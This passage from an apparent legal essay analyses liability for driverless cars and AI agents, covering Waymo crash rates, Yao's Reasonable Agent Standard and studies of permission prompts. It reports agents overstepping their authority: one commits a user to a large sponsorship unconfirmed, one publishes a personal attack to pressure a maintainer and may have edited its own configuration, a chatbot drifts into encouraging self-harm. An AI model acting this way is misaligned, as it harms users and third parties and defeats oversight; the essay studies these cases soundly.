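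The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the draft principles, explains that this driver is better than the average one. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or sometimes careless. The Law Commissions, which advised on the legislation, had also considered requiring vehicles to be safer than the average driver, or as safe as a driver who is never at fault in an accident. Everyone they consulted wanted the vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else.

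*Ten Times Safer*, an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes, argues that the British benchmark of a careful and competent driver is too low, since human driving killed more than 40,000 people in the United States in 2023. That figure is a better argument against using average drivers as the benchmark, because it includes deaths caused by people who were neither careful nor competent at the time.

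The Department for Transport also considered a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but rejected it. Trials in Britain are too small to produce significant results, accident risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have struggled to record collisions reliably. Crash figures also arrive too late to help officials decide whether to let a vehicle onto the road. The ten draft principles therefore mostly describe behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adjusting to the weather and being predictable to other road users. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach and defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to begin training as a driving examiner.

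After an accident, a court could use descriptions like these to ask whether the car noticed the cyclist and slowed down, even if it didn't know how often such cars crash. The department expects its list to help officials judge collisions in much the same way.

### Waymo's record

Rates can be very persuasive when there is plenty of data. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent, with about three where human drivers would have had 58.

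Waymo adjusts the human figure by excluding freeways, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and adding an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without that allowance, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison is available.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, also favours Waymo. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, the company's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68% lower than that of human drivers. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91%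 less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Figures that counted only the crashes a driver caused would therefore probably favour Waymo even more.

These studies compare Waymo with ordinary drivers, so they do not directly show that it meets the British standard of a careful and competent driver. But such a driver would need to have less than a fifth as many injury crashes as an ordinary driver to do better than Waymo. On these figures, Waymo would qualify for negligence treatment under Abbott's proposal and would not be negligent under Diamantis's.

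### Good averages and gross blunders

Suppose a car from System A, which has half the human crash rate, drives at full speed into a stationary school bus in clear daylight. No careful person would do this, but that makes no difference under the combined-rate test, because System A's record is good. In a June 2024 interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis accepted that there would be no liability even if a car that beat the baseline malfunctioned and killed someone.

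Excusing a careless act because of a good overall record would leave its victims with nothing. Whether or not that is fair, courts do not treat people this way. A surgeon with the best record in the hospital is still negligent if they leave a swab inside a patient. A good record may be evidence that a surgeon probably took care in an operation, but it cannot excuse a plain failure to do so.

Abbott largely avoids this problem, because a machine's good average performance only determines which kind of claim the victim can bring. Suppose a self-driving car is safer than people overall but worse at avoiding white cars. If it hit a white car, its maker would still get the benefit of the negligence rule, but would probably lose if a reasonable driver would have avoided the collision. Abbott says much the same about diagnostic software that outperforms doctors in general but misses a lung cancer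 that a doctor should have found.

People who favor judging robotaxis by their crash rates can reply that gross blunders attract far more attention than they deserve. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state highway safety offices, argued in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge these vehicles by data from millions of miles, not by "a single viral video". This is good advice for a regulator deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a court has to decide about one collision, and it would be odd to tell the jury that what happened in that collision did not matter.

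It may also be that safe machines commit few blunders. In Claims Journal's *Waymos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), an IIHS researcher says that Waymo's cars have never run off the road into trees, as people sometimes do, and that their crashes are of "less egregious types". That is reassuring about Waymo, but another system could have a good average safety record and still fail in bizarre ways.

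Changing Lanes suggests requiring a system to be about ten times safer than human drivers overall, and no worse than they are in any one set of operating conditions. The second requirement would catch a car that was dangerous in rain or in one neighbourhood, but not the collision with the school bus, unless crashes into stationary buses were common enough to form a pattern.

### Choosing the comparison group

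System B passes when compared with human drivers, fails against the combined rate, and fails by a wide margin against System A alone. If careful and competent drivers had 1.2 crashes per million miles, both System B and the newcomer would fail against them. Someone has to choose which group to use, because the formula does not determine it.

Geography matters as much as the kind of driver. In the benchmarks that Waymo uses, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A system with three injury crashes per million miles would look dangerous in Phoenix and very safe in San Francisco. That rate is also below the human average across all of Waymo's cities, so a company with a poor record in Phoenix would ask the court to use that average.

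The comparison can also depend on which crashes are counted. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. In Austin, Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found 4% more police-reportable ones, though from a small sample. The two sources cover different periods and different kinds of crash, so they don't contradict each other. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the smaller gain in San Francisco may merely reflect inconsistency in what counts as reportable.

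A legislature could settle most of this in advance, for instance by requiring comparison with drivers on similar roads in the same state and specifying which crashes count. According to Corporate Crime Reporter, Diamantis expects states to pass such laws, partly because they already collect much of the data. The British draft does some of this. The Department for Transport would accept only comparisons with human drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, in similar places and circumstances. One of the principles also says that vehicles should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, so vehicles that are safe on average could still fall short if they disproportionately endangered cyclists.

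The choice of comparison group hardly affects the result for Waymo. Its highest rate is in Los Angeles, at 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, which is less than half the lowest human benchmark, from Phoenix. The choice of group decides close cases, which are also the most likely to go to trial.

### Agents without an odometer

For a general-purpose agent, it is unclear what unit should replace miles. Suppose that an agent does 50,000 storage clean-ups in a year, makes a million deletions and destroys something valuable 20 times. Human technicians do 10,000 clean-ups, make 50,000 deletions and destroy something valuable twice. The agent makes 20 serious mistakes per million deletions and the technicians make 40, but per 10,000 clean-ups the agent makes four and the technicians make two. The combined rate for the agent and the technicians is about 21 per million deletions, or about 3.7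 per 10,000 clean-ups, so the agent passes if mistakes are counted per deletion and fails if they are counted per clean-up.

The discrepancy arises because the agent deletes four times as much per job. That may be thorough or reckless. A court would need to know which before it could choose the unit, but once it knew, it would have little need for the rate.

Ramakrishnan, who raised the baseline problem, accepts that statistical comparison is more useful for systems that do a single job. With general-purpose agents, it can be hard to say where one agent ends and another begins. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user tells a chatbot things that suggest she is suicidal. A week later she returns to the same website, talks to a different model from the same company, and gets information about tall buildings nearby. The second model had no record of the first conversation, so its act may look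 reasonable when a court judges it alone, but the same act would look careless if one model had held both conversations. It seems wrong for the company's liability to depend on how many models it runs behind one website.

Tests could supply the missing data. An expert could give the agent and a group of technicians the same thousand storage clean-ups and count the mistakes. That would settle the choice of unit, because both would do identical jobs, and it would work for any task that can be staged. It also suits Abbott's approach, since Abbott thinks it should usually be possible to find out what a computer would have done in a given situation. But testers can stage only the situations they think of. If nobody included forgotten backups among the thousand jobs, the test would not reveal that an agent always deleted them.

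### Harms too rare to count

A rate can show that a system is safe only if the system has had enough opportunities to do harm. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, as in Abbott's illustration, the probability that an equally dangerous machine drives M million miles without killing anyone is e^(−M/100). This falls below 5% at about 300 million miles, so a company would need to drive about that far without a death before it could be reasonably confident that its cars kill people less often than human drivers do. Waymo, which has more experience than most, has driven slightly less than that. Analysts have also pointed out that its cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

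For cars, crashes in which an airbag opened are a fairly good substitute for deaths as a measure of safety. Waymo counts these crashes, and human drivers would have had more than 400 of them over the distance its cars have driven. The violence of a collision is a good predictor of injury, so a system with few such crashes will probably cause few deaths. It is much less clear that a software agent's minor mistakes predict its major ones, since an agent that often leaves useless duplicates behind may be especially unlikely to delete the wrong thing.

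Rates also treat all injuries alike, regardless of severity. Replacing the number of injuries in Diamantis's formula with their total cost would make a lost database count for more than a lost spreadsheet. But then a single very large loss could decide the result, and a system that had been lucky so far would look much safer than it was. In the backup example, the agent had a 2% chance per year of destroying $3 million worth of data, so after one year at one firm there is a 98% chance that its record shows no such loss.

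A developer with a thousand such customers would expect about 20 of these losses a year, which is enough to measure, but somebody would have to collect the reports. American regulators require companies that operate driverless cars to report their crashes, including minor ones, and Waymo's figures rely on those reports. Courts would need similar reports of deleted databases and mistaken payments before they could judge software agents by how often they cause such losses.

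## The Reasonable Agent Standard and its test of design

Yao's Reasonable Agent Standard tests an agent's design, so a court can check, for example, whether the agent had a confirmation gate without knowing how often it deletes the wrong thing. A developer meets the standard if the agent's architecture and user interface "structurally enforce the planning norms constitutive of genuine shared cooperative activity". This means the developer has to build the agent to consult its user as a good partner in a joint project would.

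An expert could check the agent's code, interface and logs for the features the standard requires, so jurors would not have to decide whether the agent's output was reasonable. Yao thinks that decision takes more knowledge of machine learning than most judges and jurors have. No court has applied the standard. Yao presents it as an argument about how courts should allocate liability, mainly under American law, and accepts that nobody has yet compared it with actual judgments or with the way people rely on agents.

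### What it takes to act together

The planning norms come from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In his theory, a plan is a commitment and not just a prediction, because it rules out other options and shapes later decisions. Someone who plans to take a train at 8 p.m. cannot rationally plan to be at a concert across town at the same time. When people act together, their plans must also be compatible with each other.

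Yao lists five conditions for what Bratman calls shared cooperative activity. One of Bratman's examples is two people painting a house. Call them Ana and Ben:

1. Shared intention: each intends that they paint the house together, not merely to do some painting.
2. Interlocking subplans: each one's plan relies on the other's part, so Ana plans to paint the walls that Ben is going to scrape.
3. Mutual responsiveness: each adjusts to the other, so if Ben is slow with the front wall, Ana starts at the back.
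4. Persistence: each keeps at it as long as the other does.
5. Common knowledge: each knows all this, and knows that the other knows it.

Without interlocking intentions, people may act together only in what Bratman calls the "mafia sense", as when one person gets another to San Francisco by throwing them into the trunk of a car.

Yao's list adapts Bratman's conditions. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, finds three features in Bratman's original paper: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Yao has no separate condition for mutual support, the willingness to help the other person do their part. Yao also calls the shared intention a "we-intention", which is the philosopher John Searle's term. *Two faces of our idea of acting together* explains that Bratman's account differs from Searle's because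 it depends on practical relations between the participants, not only on their mental states. This suits Yao's purpose because a court can look for practical relations in a log.

A more serious mismatch is that Bratman (2008) confines the account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, whereas a user gives an agent instructions. Yao can accept this because the conditions serve only to diagnose what went wrong. Yao holds that current agents produce a "functional illusion" of cooperation without forming shared intentions, making commitments or taking part in common knowledge. If Ben had a new idea about the colour, he would mention it to Ana, whereas an agent might order the paint without mentioning it. Users still come to trust agents as competent partners and watch them less closely, because agents adjust to feedback, break a goal into steps and keep track of a long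 conversation.

The conditions help to explain why courts already care about who controlled the work, what they authorised, who relied on whom, and whether someone departed from an assigned job, but Yao does not derive legal rules from the philosophy. For legal support, Yao cites a rule that makes people liable for harm they cause under a common design or by substantially assisting another's wrong. Yao does not use that rule to resolve any of the four cases, which depend on more specific doctrines.

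### Three kinds of interaction

Yao distinguishes pure tool use, joint planning and autonomous drift. Joint planning has two forms, depending on whether the agent follows the human or the human follows the agent.

| Interaction | What happens | Matching legal doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | The user controls every step, as with a calculator | Ordinary product liability for defects and poor warnings |
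| Joint planning, agent follows human | The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | The control test for independent contractors |
| Joint planning, human follows agent | The agent gives advice and a person decides whether to act on it | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim or takes steps that its user never endorsed, without checking | Frolic and detour, then strict product liability |

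Under the control test, someone who hires a worker is an employer if they control how the work is done, and a client if they specify only the result. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit on the job (vicarious liability), while a client is generally not liable for an independent contractor's methods. Yao compares a user who tells an agent to book a flight to the client. If the agent books it in a harmful way, liability should fall on the developer or deployer that left the agent unconstrained, not automatically on the user.

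Negligent misrepresentation applies when an adviser, in the course of business and without reasonable care, supplies false information to someone who justifiably relies on it and suffers a loss. Yao's example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and kept defending the citations after others questioned them. The court penalised the lawyers and did not decide whether ChatGPT's developer was liable. Yao would make the developer's liability depend on the interface. If it presented the invented decisions as authorities retrieved from a database, the developer might be liable for misrepresentation. If it labelled them as unverified text and included a warning to check a legal database, the lawyers would be mainly at fault. Similarly, courts accept that a prescription drug manufacturer can discharge its duty to warn the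 patient by adequately warning the doctor.

The doctrine of frolic and detour goes back to an 1834 English case about a cart driver who left his route to visit a friend. An employer is liable for an accident if the driver goes out of his way while on the employer's business, but not if he is on "a frolic of his own". Yao's AI example is a companion chatbot that talks with a vulnerable user over a long period and gradually begins to encourage self-harm without being asked. The scenario is based on allegations in *Garcia* and a similar Texas case. Because the chatbot has abandoned any plan the user endorsed, Yao would free the user of responsibility and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

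### Four questions for the log

A long task can include several kinds of interaction, so Yao would have courts classify the harmful step and not the whole incident. The evidence is the interaction log, the time-stamped record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and system states. A court would put four questions to it:

1. Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of stated subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as an ordinary means to an end?
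3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, by doing something that was irreversible, affected a third party, had legal consequences or lay outside the user's ordinary environment?

A step that was a means to an existing goal belongs to joint planning, even if the user never authorised it. A step is drift if it was not a means to such a goal, or if the agent adopted a new final aim without proposing it to the user. The agent has a duty to ask for confirmation of a high-risk step, but the risk does not determine whether the step is joint planning or drift.

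In the backup example, deleting storage was a means of cutting the cloud bill, so the step belongs to joint planning. The firm had allowed the agent to delete things, but this deletion was irreversible and affected a customer, so the design needed a gate. Yao's standard would require one even if most users approved everything without reading it, and in this it differs from Hand's formula. The customer would still have to show that the missing gate caused the loss.

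### The four safeguards

Yao says that the standard requires four features in practice:

1. A confirmation gate must come before every high-risk action, including any financially significant one.
2. Epistemic transparency means that the interface shows sources, confidence and known gaps whenever someone might rely on the agent's advice for an important decision.
3. Runtime grounding means that the agent regularly checks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, especially during long tasks and on sensitive subjects.
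4. Forensic logging means that the company in control of the recording keeps a tamper-evident record of instructions, tool calls, approvals, permissions and checks.

The gate on high-risk steps enforces Bratman's condition of interlocking subplans by making each such step part of the user's plan before the agent takes it. Transparency enforces common knowledge, and grounding enforces mutual responsiveness. Logging supplies evidence and does not correspond to any of Bratman's conditions. No safeguard specifically enforces shared intention or persistence, so the practical requirements cover less than the definition suggests. The narrower requirements are probably better, since nobody knows how to build a shared intention into software.

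Grounding is the loosest requirement. Yao asks only for checks that are in proportion to the risk, at points where a developer could foresee trouble. Yao would accept limits on the number of tool calls, an outside program that evaluates the agent's progress, permissions that expire, or a rule that interrupts the agent when it reaches a sensitive subject.

Some products already have gates. Yao cites the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which can ask for approval before they run commands or use the network. These gates respond to technical risk, while the standard would also require them before actions such as making a large payment or publishing factual claims about someone. But a single permission request at setup does little once an agent has been running for weeks, as can happen with OpenClaw, software for running a personal agent that starts up on a schedule and sends messages across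 several platforms. Yao concedes that users may grow so used to gates that they stop reading the approval requests.

### The Davos sponsorship

Yao takes the facts of the first case from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least some meetings there. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

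Under the log questions, the agent's commitment to a sponsorship fairly clearly belongs to joint planning, although Heyneman never authorised it. His goal was to get access to Davos. The agent found contacts, negotiated with one of them and agreed to a sponsorship, which is a recognisable way of getting into an event. It would have been drift if the agent had acquired a new aim, such as promoting somebody else's company. To determine whether the agent stayed within its permissions, a court would look at the settings Heyneman had accepted.

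The agent also crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation when it committed Heyneman to a large payment. In Bratman's terms, their subplans did not interlock, because the sponsorship was part of the agent's plan but not of his. On a literal reading, the agent had crossed the boundary earlier, with its first email to a stranger, because that email affected a third party. An agent that stopped there for approval would have achieved nothing overnight.

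Requiring Heyneman's approval before the commitment would probably have prevented the trouble. He would have woken up to a request for 24,000 francs and refused it because he did not have the money. Causation is therefore easier to prove here than in a case where the user approves everything without reading it.

Under the control test, Heyneman would not automatically be responsible for the sponsorship, because the agent chose how to pursue the goal he set. Yao would consider the developer, the deployer and the company that supplied the agent's tools. Any of them might be liable if the agent could negotiate payments with no spending cap, no limits on its authority and no gate. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts or payments, a court could reduce his damages by his own share of the fault, under comparative negligence. If he lost 4,000 euros and was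 25% at fault, he would recover 3,000 euros.

Even so, this is an awkward case for negligence law. Heyneman's loss was purely financial, and courts often refuse to compensate such losses in negligence. He also got to attend the event in return for what he paid. Under contract law, whether he ever owed the organisers 24,000 francs depends on whether the agent had authority to bind him or reasonably appeared to have it.

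### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The next case changes category midway. In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners to practice on. The agent responded with a 1,100-word post attacking him personally. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

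The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to the statement Shambaugh published, the operator had set up an OpenClaw agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

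Yao divides the incident into three steps. The first, when the operator delegated the work, was joint planning with a lawful goal set by a human. The second, when the agent turned a rejection into a personal attack, moved towards drift, because nothing in the operator's instructions called for this and nobody had reviewed the facts. The third, when the agent published the post, was again a matter of joint planning, because the question was whether the system should have asked before taking a step with legal consequences.

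The middle step is hard to reconcile with Yao's own rule, which puts unauthorised means under joint planning. On Shambaugh's account, the agent attacked him to get its code accepted, and getting code accepted was its job. On that account, the attack was an outrageous means to an authorised end, much as the sponsorship was an expensive one. Yao could reply that retaliation had become an aim in itself. A court would need the agent's stated subgoals to decide, and the answer would affect what Shambaugh had to prove, because Yao would hold developers strictly liable for drift but liable for joint planning only if they were at fault.

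It is unclear from the available records who decided on the attack. Public activity data show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in, which Shambaugh considers good evidence that it was acting autonomously. The data do not include anything the operator told it in private. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. If the operator ordered the attack, it is much simpler to classify, because a human set it as the goal.

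A full log might also show who wrote the agent's personality file, a text file that OpenClaw agents read at the start of each session. Shambaugh notes that the default version includes a line addressed to the agent, "This file is yours to evolve". MJ Rathbun's file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", and the operator did not know when they had appeared. The lines would suggest careless configuration if the operator wrote them, but if the agent added them, the lack of any check on such edits looks more like a fault in OpenClaw's design.

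Yao suggests that courts could treat missing logs as evidence of defective design, or shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled the recording. This would work well against a company, but here the operator ran the agent on a private virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so that no one company could see everything it did. The remedy would therefore mainly affect the operator, whom Shambaugh would first have to identify. Yao accepts that insurance or no-fault funds are better suited to compensating victims when the liable party cannot pay.

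### What autonomous mode excuses

The operator in effect switched off the gate by saying "you respond, dont ask me". Many agents have a setting for this, often called autonomous mode, and a developer will argue that users who choose it accept the consequences.

Yao accepts the argument in part. If the system offered a meaningful way to review the agent's actions and the user knowingly gave it up, the log records that the user authorised looser control. If that choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, it can increase the user's share of the fault. It can also support a defence of assumption of risk, meaning that the injured person knowingly accepted the danger.

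A user who chooses to let an agent act without supervision does not authorize everything it does afterwards. In Yao's example, a user tells a communications agent to send replies on its own, and it invents a damaging accusation and sends it to someone. The permission to reply does not cover defamation, so the design is still defective unless it included specific warnings or narrow permissions, or made the agent check again before exceeding that permission. MJ Rathbun's operator plainly wanted replies without supervision, which makes the operator look more careless. On Yao's approach, though, that would not excuse a system that could publish personal attacks with no further check.

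Who is suing also matters. Heyneman could have accepted the risk of an expensive mistake with his own money. Shambaugh accepted no such risk, and the operator cannot waive his claim by choosing a setting. That choice could, however, give Shambaugh another person to sue and affect how the defendants divide the damages.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 machine-learning conference, warns that a provider can make users approve an agent's actions after the fact and then present a harmful outcome as the user's own decision, even though people delegate work to an agent so that they don't have to supervise every step. Yao's conditions for a valid waiver partly guard against this, because an approval that comes after the action, or covers everything the agent might do, is neither informed nor specific. But a court would have to examine what the user actually saw, not just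 whether the agent had a gate.

### Contractors and employees who cannot pay

The analogy with independent contractors explains why the user may escape liability, but not why the developer should bear it. Suppose a homeowner hires a roofer, who carelessly drops a tile on a neighbour. The homeowner is generally not liable, but the neighbour can sue the roofer. Nobody can sue an AI agent, which, as *Agents Aren't Agents* points out, cannot make agreements, own property or lose a licence. To explain why the developer should be liable, Yao compares it to a company that gave the contractor dangerous tools and put no limits on their use. That is a separate argument and needs its own support from negligence or product liability.

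A simpler fix is to treat the company that provides the agent as the contractor. *Agents Aren't Agents* considers this the only plausible way to apply the law of agency, with the provider fully responsible for what its software does. Heyneman would then be the client of a company that had done its work badly. This approach reaches much the same result as Yao without requiring a court to treat software as a roofer. It leaves open how that company and the developer of the model it uses should divide the damages.

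It is also debatable whether a user has as little control as a contractor's client. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, assume that whoever delegates a task to an agent exercises enough control to be vicariously liable. They add that people who delegate can be liable for their own carelessness in selecting or supervising an agent, and that ordering materials for a public library calls for closer supervision than booking a holiday. The contractor analogy seems fair in the case of Heyneman, who gave one instruction and went to bed. It is less convincing for a firm that connects an agent to its customers' storage and can monitor the agent all day. If such a firm replaced a technician with the agent, treating the agent as a contractor would give the firm the reduced liability that Ayres and Balkin object to.

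The frolic doctrine fits even less well. It normally protects an employer and leaves the victim with a claim against the employee. Yao uses it to release the user, then makes the developer strictly liable on other grounds. The doctrine is unnecessary in the chatbot case, because the user was the person harmed and nobody would have held her vicariously liable for her own injury.

A developer could also use the analogy in its own defence, arguing that it is the agent's employer and so is not liable for the agent's frolics. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that some scholars have proposed employers' liability partly to limit what providers owe for unforeseeable behaviour, and argues that the doctrine doesn't suit AI. To decide whether an employee was on a frolic, courts ask whether the employee was doing assigned work or serving a personal purpose. In one case, a drunken seaman opened valves on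 a drydock and flooded it, and his employer was liable because such conduct was a foreseeable risk of employing seamen. In another, a truck driver caused an accident while chatting on the phone, and the employer was not liable because the call had nothing to do with work.

With rare exceptions, an AI agent has no private interests to pursue. *Agents Aren't Agents* therefore finds it more natural to treat every deviation as part of the job and hold the provider fully responsible. For the chatbot, this gives nearly the same result as Yao's approach, although Yao holds the developer liable because the agent left the job.

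Negligent misrepresentation carries over best, because it does not require the software to stand in for a person. A company supplies information, someone relies on it, and the usual elements apply to the company. But the reliance must be justified, and a lawyer who has heard of *Mata v. Avianca* will struggle to show that it was reasonable to file citations without looking them up.

### A standard of care for cases of strict liability

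Yao offers the Reasonable Agent Standard as a standard of care for developers and lists runtime grounding as one of its requirements. Grounding is mainly supposed to prevent drift, but Yao makes the developer strictly liable for drift. If liability is really strict, it should not matter how careful the developer was.

Suppose the companion chatbot had a grounding mechanism that asked every twenty messages whether the conversation was still what the user wanted. A distressed user kept answering yes, and the chatbot went on to encourage self-harm. If developers are liable for all harm from drift, this developer is liable despite the mechanism. But Yao identifies the defect as the lack of a mandatory grounding mechanism, and this chatbot had one, so on that reading the developer might not be liable.

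The victim's family would answer that asking a distressed person for confirmation is a poor check, and that a separate program should have monitored the conversation for signs of self-harm. The developer would reply that such a program costs too much or raises too many false alarms. Jurors would then weigh the safeguard against its burden, as they do in negligence cases and, as Gabison and Xian note, in some design-defect cases. Yao is therefore most coherent if the four safeguards describe a reasonable alternative design and "strict" liability for drift means liability for failing to adopt it.

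On this reading, the label still makes some difference, because under product liability the family could concentrate on the chatbot and would not have to prove what its developers knew or how they had behaved. But product liability applies only if the chatbot is a product. Gabison and Xian say that software has features of both products and services, and that courts decide between them on the facts of each case. If the chatbot were ruled a service, the family would usually have to prove negligence, and the missing or inadequate grounding would be evidence that the developer had not taken reasonable care.

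## Whether the required safeguards work

A negligence claim can depend on whether an agent's confirmation gate stops anything, which is harder to establish than whether the agent has one. Yao concedes that the other safeguards need testing as much as gates do, because displays of uncertainty may overload users and frequent checks may encourage people to work around them. In 2026, several companies and universities published relevant figures, mostly about coding agents.

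### How agents ask for permission

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Codex can edit files and run commands freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks before doing anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use of Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user.

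Both companies now offer a second AI model that answers most of these requests instead of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans have worked this way since August unless the user or an administrator chose otherwise. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other apps.

Consumer agents are less consistent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June. In its ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT asked about every action that needed permission. In agent mode, where it operates a remote browser, the paper found no way to set permissions, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created a draft email without asking even when its "Needs approval" setting was on. An expert who looked only at the settings screen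 would have recorded an approval requirement without learning that it did not always work.

The rules behind Claude Code's automated check mostly support Yao's complaint that coding agents guard against technical risks more than legal ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes more than twenty default rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unverified code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The rules include mass deletion of cloud storage, so the check might well have stopped the deletion in the backup example. None plainly covers an email that accepts a sponsorship, or a personal attack posted to a blog that the operator had told the agent to write.

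Gates on legal commitments are harder to build than gates on deletions, because contracts lack the recognisable form of a deletion command. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built a classifier that sorts an agent's tools by what they can do, such as spend, send or delete. When Yan simulated a ban on each type of action, the classifier missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped. It also reads only a tool's description, not the content of a request, so it could recognise that Heyneman's agent was sending an email but not that the email committed him to 24,000 francs.

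### What people do with the requests

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests are harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how people respond to a harmful request, the company hired 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

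Anthropic published these figures to justify changing its product, and the testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. People guarding their own data would probably do better, but they would have to do far better for this kind of gate to be reliable.

Surveys also suggest that many people don't read permission requests carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Fewer than half said they read requests carefully, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

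In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% did this. It was more common among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a concerning practice than among those who did not (70% against 43%), and a difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. This is only a correlation, but it gives little reason to think that warning people about the danger would solve the problem.

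Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Other users write standing rules, such as one allowing any Python program, which in practice allows nearly anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same kind of rule among OpenAI's own staff. Such a rule is hardly the specific waiver that Yao would require before counting it against the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 problem reports, of which 80 involved users who had approved actions automatically and 31 involved requests that did not make clear what the command would do.

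People did much better in Yan's experiment, in which 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated personal agent for a day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action refused about 60% of those seven, or 68% if we exclude a harmless call to the airport that most of them allowed. The requests were in plain language and gave the recipient or the amount of money. Bad requests were also common, which gave people a reason to keep checking, whereas a real agent might make hundreds of harmless requests before a dangerous one.

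Answering requests also takes time. These participants spent about eight seconds on each decision, so the 720 requests in OpenAI's sample would take about an hour and a half to answer.

Yan had another group decide in advance, which could save users time, by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action separately.

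In the backup example, the gate was justified if it stopped at least a third of bad deletions. A gate as ineffective as the one in Anthropic's test would stop far fewer than that, while one as effective as Yan's would stop far more. A developer can make the gate more effective by having the agent ask rarely and state the consequences plainly. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Yao's definition of high risk makes it harder to ask rarely, because it includes every action that affects a third party. If an agent asked before every email, its user would be in the habit of clicking "approve" by the time an email needed checking.

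### When a human approver counts as care

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, rejects the argument that a company took reasonable care because a person approved an AI system's action. Laws such as the EU's AI Act require people to oversee high-risk systems, but in Htin's view they assume that the overseers are capable of it. Selbst argued, for example, that doctors cannot check medical software that is useful because it detects what doctors cannot.

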